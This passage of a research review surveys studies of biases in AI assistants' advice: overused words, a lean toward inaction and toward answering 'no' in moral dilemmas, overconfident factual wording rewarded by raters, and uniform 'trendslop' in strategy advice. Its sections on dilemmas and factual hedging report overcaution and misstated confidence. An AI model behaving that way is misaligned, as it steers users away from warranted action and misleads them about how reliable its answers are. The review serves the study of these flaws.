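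### Does preference training cause the overused words?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters are responsible for models' overuse of certain words. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue the first halves of 9,853 scientific abstracts. One version had been trained only to predict text, and the other had also received instruction and preference training. The version with the additional training used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with about 4.

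They then made 30 pairs of abstracts of matching length, with many more of these words in one version than in the other. The raters came from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because companies often recruit there for this kind of work. The raters chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

A lean this small could still shape a model, but the evidence for it is weaker than the researchers' main test suggests. That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, which makes 52.4% look clearly different from an even split. In a statistical model that allows for differences between raters and between abstracts, the figure is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The experiment did not directly test the best-known AI words, including "delve", because the researchers had removed them. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", raters tended to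 choose the other one.

The two Llama versions also differ in more than preference training. Before that stage, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested open models after each stage and found that this step does more than any other to make their word choices resemble those of other models. When asked to pick a word, one OLMo model never said "serendipity" before fine-tuning but said it 14% of the time afterwards. The two later stages, including preference training, reduced this to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, so the model can't simply have copied a common answer.

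*Not X, but When* (2026), a study of Chinese, also counts against a simple explanation. It measured an overused construction of the "not this, but that" kind. Commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. Ten of twelve open models used it less than 0.5 times, even though most of the twelve had been fine-tuned and some had also had preference training. The cause may therefore lie in the commercial companies' data or methods. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines the same kind of construction, says preference training is probably the decisive source but acknowledges that this is an inference.

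Developers can sometimes trace a habit themselves. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI says that many small incentives shape a model's behaviour and that this habit developed gradually, with no failed test to reveal it. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in its coding app never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

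Preference training is probably one of several causes of the overused words, and the remedy depends on the cause. Juzek and Ward suggest a more varied group of raters, but this would do little about words the model already overused before raters compared any of its answers.

### Why words can be counted when most decisions cannot

Researchers could detect these shifts because millions of dated texts and recordings from before ChatGPT provide a baseline, and a computer can find a word like "delve" in all of them. ChatGPT also launched on a known date, and for about 18 months most users had the same model, which used certain words unusually often. Hardly anything else would have made people say "meticulous" more often.

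Decisions rarely leave a comparable record. Nobody keeps a dated record of apologies between friends, and records of resignations or house purchases don't show whether the person had taken an assistant's advice. The spread of these words into human writing is therefore evidence that a shared bias can reach a population, but not that the biases in advice have done so.

People's words are also much easier to change than their beliefs. "Mug" and "cup" name the same object, so participants who switched had no reason to resist. Someone told that their plan is sound, or that a policy will fail, can weigh the claim against their own experience and interests. Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking could spread the same way, but their data don't show whether they can. A podcast host who has picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT can use it to praise or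 mock a government report.

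## Moral dilemmas and doubtful facts: caution in some answers, overconfidence in others

The common complaint that AI assistants "hedge" covers several habits: advising against action, tending to answer "no", expressing doubt about a fact and declining to take a side. These habits don't have to occur together, since an assistant can advise against something with complete confidence. They also push decisions in different directions.

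*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 people in the US and to four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (as listed in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to expose unethical practices at work, a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result. The models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. In the other nine, self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, and the models were more altruistic than people.

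According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't, such as when someone only had to stay in a useful job they hated. This may be because the models are about equally biased toward altruism and inaction, so the two biases would cancel when helping takes action and reinforce each other when it doesn't.

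### Telling a preference for inaction from a preference for "no"

A model's "no" to "Should I do it?" may reflect a negative judgement of the result, a bias towards inaction or a bias towards the word "no". To tell these apart, researchers have to reverse both the wording of the question and what happens if the person does nothing.

In an example adapted from 404 Media, a person has to choose between an important call and a roommate with a serious problem. The table shows how a model with only one bias would answer four versions of the question.

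| Situation and question | Leans toward helping | Leans toward inaction | Leans toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: "Do I leave to help?" | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: "Do I stay on it?" | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: "Do I leave to join the call?" | No | No | No |
| With the roommate: "Do I stay and help?" | Yes | Yes | No |

A real model can have all three leans at once, and averages can separate them. Suppose a model answers "yes" to these questions 50%, 30%, 10% and 70% of the time, in that order. The overall average is 40%, so the model leans toward "no". It averages 50% "yes" for staying put and 30% for leaving, so it also leans toward inaction. It averages 60% "yes" for helping and 20% for the call, so it favours helping too.

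Cheung and colleagues found both a preference for inaction and a preference for "no" in a second study with 474 people and in a third with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reported that in the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models. An earlier version of the research, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as an exception to the preference for "no" in the second study.

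An assistant that leans toward answering "no" discourages someone who asks "Should I tell her?" but reassures someone who asks "Was I wrong to tell her?", so the lean isn't really a form of caution.

### Where the two leans come from

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan reports that the version trained for chatbot use showed both leans strongly. Neither the version trained only to predict text nor Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed either lean. So fine-tuning doesn't always produce these leans, and the likely cause is something specific to chatbot training.

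The comparison covers one family of models, and it doesn't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of the other steps that make a chatbot. It also doesn't mean that chatbot training makes models favor "no" in general, because similar training made other Llama models lean further toward "yes" in forecasts.

Maier, one of the study's authors, told Dolan that asking people to rate answers isn't enough to detect such biases. That seems right, because a rater normally compares two answers to the same question. "No, don't leave the call" and "No, don't stay on the call" can each look sensible, and people notice the contradiction only when they compare the two.

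### How widely models share the lean

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite defaults. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it down. In the first version, the friend will do it only if asked, and the question is whether to ask. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so its answers don't follow from a view about which result is better.

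A model that answered by coin toss would choose inaction both times in 25% of dilemmas and action both times in another 25%. The difference between these two rates is therefore a better guide to a lean than the inaction rate alone. (In the model names, B stands for billions of parameters, a measure of size.)

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
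| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | +42.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16.4 |

Seven of the eight models leaned toward inaction, and within each family the larger model leaned less. Gemini leaned toward action, which offsets a little of the other models' bias. Most of these models are now outdated, and if larger models still lean less, the largest current assistants may lean only weakly.

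The figures also overstate how often models would choose inaction both times in a typical dilemma. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a simulated panel of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, disagreed. The eight models chose inaction both times in about 30% of these, compared with about 17% of a random sample from the full pool. Choosing inaction also means answering "no" in both versions, so a model that favoured "no" would get the same score as one that favoured inaction.

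The inaction rate fell on average when prompts had the models reason step by step before answering, or first state the moral principle that applied. It rose when prompts had them give a tentative answer and then argue against it. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early "no" tends to persist because the reasoning that follows justifies it. But the prompts that lowered the rate also made the models choose action both times more often, so they replaced part of the bias with its opposite.

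### An example: whether to report a colleague

Suppose an employee discovers that a colleague has been inflating expense claims and asks an assistant, "Should I report him?" A bias toward inaction and a bias toward answering "no" both favour silence. If the employee asks "Should I keep quiet?" instead, the bias toward inaction still favours silence, but the bias toward "no" favours reporting.

Like the lean toward "yes" in forecasts, the lean toward "no" cancels only to the extent that people vary their wording. If 80 of every 100 employees ask whether to report a colleague, 20 ask whether to keep quiet, and the lean changes one decision in ten, the first group makes 8 fewer reports and the second makes 2 more, for a net loss of 6. Varying the wording doesn't cancel the lean toward inaction, which is a fixed-direction bias toward silence on this subject because nearly everyone who asks about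 reporting a colleague has so far said nothing.

People already tend to prefer harm that follows from inaction over harm they cause by acting, so an assistant with the same preference would strengthen that bias rather than correct it. Cheung and colleagues measured the advice but not its effect on people, and Maier told Dolan that the size of that effect was still an open question.

*Mind the Gap* gives a reason to doubt that models always favour silence. It presented several models with 1,296 whistleblowing scenarios, varying how serious the crime was and how close the wrongdoer was to the person deciding. The models chose to report more often when asked what they would do themselves than when asked what people would do. Their training to uphold rules may make them more likely to report, partly offsetting their tendency toward inaction. But the study compared the models' choices with their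 own predictions about people, so it doesn't show whether they recommend reporting more or less often than people actually report.

### Confident wording about facts

On factual questions, the older evidence shows overconfidence instead. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test. With a plain prompt, at most 5% of answers indicated any level of certainty. With prompts that encouraged the models to show their reasoning or their certainty, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% expressed doubt.

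The confident answers were right only 53% of the time, and those that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, but it made the answers sound far more reliable than they were.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to such wording. They asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI's answer. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when it began confidently, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it began with doubt. They also chose to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. An assistant can therefore mislead people about how reliable it is by leaving out its doubt, even if it never claims to be certain.

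In further experiments, people played 50 rounds in which they gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up instead. Five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 rounds lowered people's scores, and the scores stayed lower in later rounds, when the wording was accurate again. Five hesitantly worded right answers also lowered scores. Each version of the game had only 25 players, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

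Training on human judgments seems to be part of the cause. When Zhou and colleagues examined the comparisons developers use for preference training, they found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a matching bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. (This is different from a taste for vagueness, because an answer can be vague and still sound sure of itself.)

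*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* also tested two corrections. One adds stated confidence to the examples that train the reward model, so that it can learn when confidence is justified. The other adjusts each answer's score during training based on how it compares with a running average of earlier scores. Both brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy without making the models noticeably worse at their tasks, so preference training does not have to make models overconfident.

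The error rates from 2023 don't describe current assistants, which know far more. More recent work on forecasting, such as the AIA Forecaster report, found probabilities that were too close to 50%. The two results are compatible, because a model can be too hesitant when it estimates the probability of a future event and too confident when it states a fact in words. A developer who reduced hedging everywhere might improve the forecasts but make the factual answers worse.

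### An example: a doubtful medical fact

Suppose someone asks whether they can safely take a cold remedy with a prescription drug. The assistant's information points to "yes", but answers like this are right only 80% of the time (an invented figure). The assistant replies, "Yes, you can take them together."

Whether the person should rely on that answer depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, G the gain from relying on a right answer instead of checking, and L the loss from relying on a wrong one. Relying on it is better than checking when pG is larger than (1−p)L, which means

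p > L / (G + L)

If taking a harmful combination is 20 times as bad as having to call the pharmacist, the person should rely on the answer only when it is more than about 95% likely to be right. At 80%, they should call. The plain wording leaves out this uncertainty, which makes them more likely to take both drugs.

If the assistant had wrongly said that the drugs clash, the same confident wording would have pushed the person to skip a useful medicine. Overconfidence therefore strengthens the effect of an error in either direction, because it makes people more likely to follow the answer. If every user of a model gets the same wrong fact, as they often will, confident wording can lead many of them to make the same decision based on it.

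### Neutral in general, decided in particular cases

Assistants can also avoid taking sides on contested questions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions about subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, then gave them concrete cases in which they had to choose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a choice in the concrete cases, but it stayed neutral on the general questions 84% of the time on average, even though it was asked to pick one of two answers.

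An assistant's advice may still lean one way even if its general statements are neutral, since someone who asks what to do about a particular quarrel or investment gets a concrete answer. However, the study doesn't show that Claude's choices leaned consistently in any direction. Gu and colleagues left Claude out of that analysis because it had stated too few general views to compare with its choices.

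GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did state general views, but their choices often departed from them. The probability of following a given principle changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT and 36 for Gemini between the general question and the concrete cases. In one case, a worker who contributed 5% less than others insisted on equal bonuses. GPT attributed the worker's insistence to self-interest when the worker was "your colleague", but to the difficulty of measuring performance when the worker was "you".

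Some of these departures are reasonable. GPT accepted sacrificing one person to save five but wouldn't make a car swerve into two people to save five, which Gu and colleagues count as a deviation. Many people who accept the first would hesitate over the second. A general question also leaves out details that might settle a particular case, so a judge may refuse to say whether breaking a promise is wrong but still rule on a contract.

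Neutrality can limit how far an assistant shifts a population's views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would divert a runaway trolley from several people toward one. GPT-4o said "yes" 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and most of its other answers discussed the dilemma without choosing a side. The reasoning model o1-mini said "yes" 99.2% of the time. Across many users, GPT-4o's advice would partly cancel out, while o1-mini's would push nearly all of them the same way. Making an assistant more decisive can therefore turn random error into bias if it settles on a wrong answer.

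### When caution is justified

Caution is most justified when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo. An employee can still report the colleague after waiting a week, but can't fully take back a false accusation. The assistant has also heard only one side and doesn't know the workplace. It might reasonably advise checking the receipts or talking to an ombudsman first, but a yes-or-no test doesn't allow that answer.

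Choosing inaction under both defaults can be reasonable too. Some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a person who accepts one of them may answer "no" in both versions of a dilemma without contradiction. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. A default can also be evidence. They give the example of a model that would let an already scheduled operation go ahead but wouldn't arrange an unscheduled one. This looks like bias if the scenario says the patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases. But in a real hospital, a doctor's decision to schedule the operation is some reason to think the patient needs it.

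None of this justifies favouring inaction whatever the stakes. A researcher could check for this habit by keeping the evidence in a case fixed and varying the consequences. Warranted caution about reporting a colleague should weaken if he is falsifying safety tests instead of expense claims, and strengthen if a false report would ruin him. If the advice barely changes across these cases, the assistant isn't taking the consequences into account.

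For facts, we need a large set of answers that records the exact wording of each, whether it was right, and how much harm a mistake would have done. Doubt is excessive if hedged answers are right as often as unhedged ones. It is also excessive if hedged answers are less reliable but still right more often than the threshold L/(G + L), because the user would then do better to rely on them than to check. Unhedged answers that are right less often than this threshold are too confident, even if most of them are true.

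Moral and personal advice is harder to judge because no answer key exists. Researchers could randomly assign undecided people to an assistant that encourages action or one that encourages waiting, then follow them and record the harm from wrongly acting and from wrongly waiting. For workplace reports, they would count both false accusations and misconduct that continued because people stayed silent. Employers usually have records of accusations, but unreported misconduct seldom appears in any record, so data from ordinary cases would make silence look safer than it is.

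## Business strategy advice and the claim that models favour measurable options

Managers also ask assistants for advice, and a shared bias could push a whole industry in one direction. For the *Harvard Business Review* article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven leading models choose between two strategies for each of seven common business dilemmas. They concluded that the models' advice follows management fashion rather than the company's circumstances, and called it "trendslop".

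### What the models recommended

Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that researchers ran about 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, and the form of the prompt, such as an open question or a request for pros and cons. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* summarises the models' main preferences.

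| Choice | What the models recommended |
|---|---|
| Differentiation (a distinctive product or brand) or commoditisation (competing on low cost) | Differentiation, in almost all models |
| Augmentation (AI helps workers) or automation (AI replaces them) | Augmentation, nearly always |
| Long term or short term | Long term |
| Exploration (new opportunities) or exploitation (existing strengths) | ChatGPT tended toward exploration, other models more toward exploitation |

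The other three choices were centralisation or decentralisation, competition or collaboration, and radical or incremental change. The models consistently chose the same side on most of the seven. Describing the company in detail reduced the biases only modestly, and rewording the prompt often changed little.

IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* quotes a social media post that exaggerates the finding, claiming that every model gave the same answer every time, regardless of context. The split over exploration contradicts that claim.

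When the models didn't have to choose, they often recommended both options, such as differentiation and low costs. The University of Duisburg-Essen calls this the "hybrid trap", because companies that try to do both can end up with no clear priorities. Such advice also gives little help to a manager who can pursue only one.

Any test of this kind also has to account for the order of the options. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 judged which of two sets of items was more similar to a third. They chose the first set 63% of the time, and telling them that the order didn't matter made no significant difference. Averaging over many prompts with different orders, labels and wording brought this to almost exactly 50%.

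Averaging over the two orders would not remove a preference for differentiation. If a model recommended differentiation 83% of the time when it came first and 57% when it came second (invented figures), order would move the rate 13 points up or down, but the average would still be 70%. In ordinary use, the effect of order cancels across managers only if they don't tend to list their favourite plan first. If they do, the model would lean towards whichever plan each manager already prefers, which is a user-relative bias.

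### Can the same advice be right for everyone?

Romasanta and colleagues expected that a model would vary its answers if it attended to the details of each situation. This would be right only if the best strategy differs between scenarios and they contain enough information to identify it. The scenarios have no known right answers, so uniform advice could be sound on average.

Suppose differentiation is the better strategy for 70% of companies. An adviser who always recommends it is right 70% of the time. An adviser who recommends it to a random 70% of companies gives more varied advice but is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An adviser who studies each company and is right 65% of the time also does worse than the one who always recommends differentiation. In this example, varied advice is better only if it is right for more than 70% of companies.

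The preference for long-term strategies is the best evidence of real error. In the Duisburg-Essen study, it persisted even where short-term measures might be critical for survival. We don't need outcome data to see that a company with two months of cash left needs money before it needs a ten-year plan. Researchers could test more cases like this, changing one decisive fact at a time and checking whether the recommendation changes.

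The names of the options may also matter. "Commoditisation" sounds like something that happens to a failing company, while "cost leadership" sounds like a plan, and is a well-established one. If the models' preference shrank when the prompt described both strategies in neutral terms, the wording would explain part of the result. The preference would still matter for managers who use the fashionable terms, but less for those who describe their actual choices.

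Some business tasks have a known best answer. In the newsvendor problem, a shop orders stock before it knows demand and can't sell the leftovers. It should order enough to cover demand with probability (price − cost)/price. If an item sells for $12 and costs $3, that's 75%, so with demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, the shop should order about 75. If the item costs $9, it should order about 25. People typically order too few of the $3 item and too many of the $9 item. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found that language models consistently repeated this mistake and shifted their orders toward recent demand more than people do.

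The direction of the newsvendor error depends on the profit margin, so part of the error cancels in the total stock of a market that sells both high-margin and low-margin items, but it still costs each shop money. Liu and colleagues also found that models built for efficiency could beat more complex ones on some of these problems, so a manager can't assume that the most powerful assistant gives the best advice.

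For open-ended strategy questions, researchers often use expert opinion in place of an answer key. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models' rankings of 60 business models with those of human experts. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'. This suggests that combining evaluations reduces random error, but it can't rule out a bias that the experts share, because experts read the same management books.

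### What outcome data can show

Uniform advice seems to have helped in one case, personal investment. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a US wealth management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' trades, and used differences in when they adopted the assistant to estimate its effect. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that investors lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those with the least diversified portfolios.

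This is unusually good evidence of uptake because it records what people did with their money rather than what they said they would do. The benefit is a calculated expected return at a given level of risk, so it doesn't show that these investors earned more. People who start using an assistant may have been about to reorganise their savings anyway, and differences in timing may not fully remove that problem. Still, a bias that steers everyone toward the same option can be an improvement when their own choices would be worse.

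A comparable study of strategy would randomly give some companies an assistant's advice and others their usual advice, then follow profits and survival for several years. Showing that the advice matches what successful companies do wouldn't be enough, because a company that is already rich can afford to build a distinctive brand and plan for the long term. The study would also need to randomise whole markets, with one company getting the advice in some and every company getting it in others, because the results could be quite different.

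### When every rival gets the same advice

Suppose ten companies serve a market in which premium customers yield $60 million in profit and price-conscious customers yield $40 million. The companies that serve each group split its profit equally. Four companies sell premium products and make $15 million each. The other six compete on price and make about $6.7 million each.

An assistant that tells one of the six companies to move upmarket gives good advice, because that company will then share the $60 million with four others and make $12 million. If all six follow the same advice, all ten companies make $6 million each. The six are worse off than before, and nobody serves the price-conscious customers.

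A market can correct this, because any company that went back to cheap products would have $40 million to itself. But a company can't rebuild a factory or a reputation quickly, so the mistake could last for years. The example also assumes that all premium products are alike. "Differentiate" is broad advice, and ten companies could follow it in ten different ways and compete less directly than before. Index funds are a different case, because one person's decision to buy them doesn't make them much less suitable for the next person.

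The danger is therefore greater when assistants also suggest the same way to be different. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, reports that Cody Collier asked 65 models from 30 companies a series of everyday questions and collected 127,918 answers. When the question was what to study, 90% of the answers were computer science. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models mostly gave the same second choice. Giving the models specific information about the user's situation, or a random number to choose with, did change the answers.

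Neely infers that competitors who ask the same few models will get the same list of risks and the same recommended moves. Collier ran his experiment alone and it has not been peer reviewed, although an independent recount of his data found the same pattern with slightly different figures. The experiment also left out system prompts and memory. A company that supplies its own sales records may get more distinctive advice than these results suggest, though detailed descriptions made only a modest difference in the strategy study.

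In Digiday's *Marketing strategists search for a solution to AI's all-too predictable outputs*, advertising strategists say that assistants are less useful because their ideas are predictable. One of the strategists, Zoe Scaman, set up a version of Claude to criticise her writing and says it rejects about 80% of what she writes. Strategists' living depends on originality, so they are probably more alert to the problem than most managers.

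How people use the tool also seems to matter. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students. The students generated more alternatives with a model's help. Their alternatives became less strategically focused when the model also helped them define the problem, but not when it helped only with later stages. A biased assistant could therefore have more influence on a manager who asks "What is our problem?" than on one who asks it to assess a list of plans.

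In *Generative AI and cognitive biases in strategic decision-making*, Cristofaro, Giardino and Augier (2026) asked 273 business professionals to make a decision about entering a market. Those who used AI moderately showed less bias than those who used it lightly or heavily, especially when they questioned and compared its answers. If participants chose how much to use AI, the moderate users may simply have been more careful people.

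### Where the shared direction comes from

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the lean to the training text. Words such as "differentiation", "augmentation" and "collaboration" have positive associations in modern business writing, while "commodification" and "hierarchy" have negative ones. McBride (2026) similarly argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that models are sensitive to how often patterns occur in their training data. Developers train on much of the same text, which may help explain why models from different companies lean the same way, and why models share wrong answers.

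How often a view appears in the training text doesn't by itself explain near-uniform advice. If 70% of the relevant text favours differentiation, a model that matched the text would recommend it 70% of the time, while one that always gave its most likely answer would recommend it every time. Something in how the model is trained or run would have to make it give the majority view so consistently. The split over exploration also needs an explanation, which could be more balanced text on that subject or differences in later training.

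Another possibility is that models copy what they read about people's behaviour, even when the text gives them no reason to. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had equal value but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 of one currency or 10 of the other with equal probability, and a certain payment in one currency. When favouring the popular currency did not lower the expected winnings, 37.5% of the runs took the certain payment only if it was in that currency. When it halved the expected winnings, 17% still did.

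In a second experiment, the models were told that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like better, since anyone would take the larger amount if the two currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and in its explanations GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred Tenits.

The other experiments concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The researchers measured it with λ, the weight of a loss divided by the weight of a gain of the same size. Models became more loss averse after reading about loss-averse people, and a study of 43 people influenced them as much as one of 10,583. GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 with no paper to read to 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people (λ = 1.96), even though the paper describes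 loss aversion as a bias. Qwen's λ rose much less, to 1.17.

By analogy, a model trained on many accounts of companies choosing differentiation might recommend it even if those accounts call it a fad. The experiments don't establish this, because the reports were in the prompt rather than the training data. The prompt with the scientific abstracts also told the models to answer using "only" the information provided. A model could reasonably interpret that as an instruction to choose as the people in the paper did, so this part of the study may measure instruction-following as well as imitation. The currency experiments are more convincing because they didn't include that instruction.

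Preference training is a third possible explanation, since raters may like advice that sounds modern and considerate. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory (2025)* found that models differ in how readily they cooperate in games. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept cooperating even when the prompt told it to be selfish, and the paper suggests that each model's training strongly influences such choices. Differences in training could explain why models disagree about exploration, but they are weaker evidence for a shared bias.

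More capable models won't necessarily lose the lean. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that tested several families of models on many classic experiments, reports that larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. Strategy involves both, because a manager has to judge what will happen and decide which risks to accept. Running the seven dilemmas on the same model before and after preference training would show how much that training adds to the lean.

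### Do assistants favour what is easy to measure?

A different worry about AI advice is that it favours options with measurable results. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises a similar concern in his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), where he warns that machine learning could slowly lead to catastrophe by making society better at achieving whatever it can measure. Training improves a system at whatever its developers can score. A delivery company can score minutes per parcel more easily than customer trust, and past some point it may speed up deliveries in ways that reduce that trust.

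*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* restates the argument as the claim that easy goals are already easier to pursue than hard ones, but that the difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. The paper gives reasons to doubt that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't present them as decisive.

Christiano's argument is about which goals society will achieve. It doesn't imply that an assistant will recommend measurable options, so that claim needs separate evidence. Rater approval is measurable, but a model trained on it could learn to praise trust, vision and culture if that's what raters like to read.

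Experiments provide good evidence that people overweight numbers. In *Does counting change what counts*, Chang and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with about 23,000 participants in total. Participants faced trade-offs, such as choosing between an employee who was more likely to advance and one who was more likely to stay. The researchers randomly varied which quality they gave as a number and which they described in words or showed in a picture. People shifted toward the option that was better on the quality given as a number. The researchers attribute this partly to ease of comparison, since 80% and 60% are easier to compare than "likely" and "fairly likely".

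There seems to be no published test of the same effect in language models. Researchers could easily run one by describing the two employees to an assistant, with retention as a percentage and advancement in words, then swapping the formats to see whether the recommendation changes. Since the employees are the same in both versions, researchers wouldn't need to know which recommendation is right. Models might show the human bias because they learned from human writing, or show less of it because comparing verbal descriptions takes them no extra effort.

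The strategy study counts somewhat against the claim. A company can measure this quarter's costs and the wages it saves through automation far more easily than the value of a distinctive brand or a ten-year plan, and the models favoured the brand and the plan. But the models were choosing between broad strategies, not between the same facts presented in different formats. A model could favour long-term strategies in general and still give too much weight to the one factor expressed as a number.

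### Easy to measure and easy to defend

The favoured strategies may all be easy to defend in words. Hardly anyone objects to a plan to invest in people and focus on the long term, and recommending both options is even safer because critics can't say that either was left out. A rater who compares two pieces of advice sees the arguments but not the company's results five years later. Preference training could therefore reward good arguments more reliably than good decisions, though this is a conjecture.

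Measurability and ease of defence often go together, but they can come apart, as in these invented examples.

| | Easy to defend in words | Hard to defend in words |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to measure** | Cut energy waste by 10% | Close a loss-making factory in a poor town |
| **Hard to measure** | Build a culture of innovation | Back the founder's hunch |

A model that favours measurable options should prefer closing the factory to building the culture, while one that favours defensible options should prefer building the culture. Comparing only the energy plan with the founder's hunch would not show which bias a model has, because both biases favour the energy plan.

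*Incumbent Advantage (2026)* offers some evidence that wording matters in recommendations. In its experiment, three models chose between a well-known brand and a fictional one with identical specifications, and only the fictional brand's description included added persuasive text. Claims of authority, such as clinical trials, and user testimonials overcame the models' preference for the known brand 50% to 73% of the time. Overt sales pressure, such as claims of scarcity, did so only about 10% to 13% of the time.

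Some of that response is reasonable, since a clinical trial would be a good reason to choose a product if it had really taken place. Exaggeration also made claims less persuasive to the models. In one model, moderate claims of authority succeeded 55% of the time and aggressive ones only 9%. The results suggest that a plan gains more from sounding well supported than from being pushed hard, but the experiment didn't test whether claims that include figures work better than equally strong claims that don't. To isolate the effect of figures, a researcher could write each clinical-trial claim twice, once with the size of the benefit as a percentage and once in words.

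## Choices delegated to AI agents, and how small biases compound

A manager can read an assistant's strategy recommendation and reject it, but an AI agent, a model that can search, book and pay as well as write, may complete a purchase before anyone looks at it. Uptake, one of the four links between a biased answer and a shift in a population, is then complete because the user gets whatever the agent picks. The remaining questions are whether different agents are biased in the same direction and whether anything corrects the choice afterwards.

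### A simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure what influences an agent's choices. In each trial the agent saw a screenshot of eight products of one kind, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four. It was told to buy one for a person who had given no particular requirements. Between trials the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts. They also randomly reassigned three badges: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the platform's own endorsement) and a notice that few items remained. Because these changes were random, they can't reflect differences in product quality.

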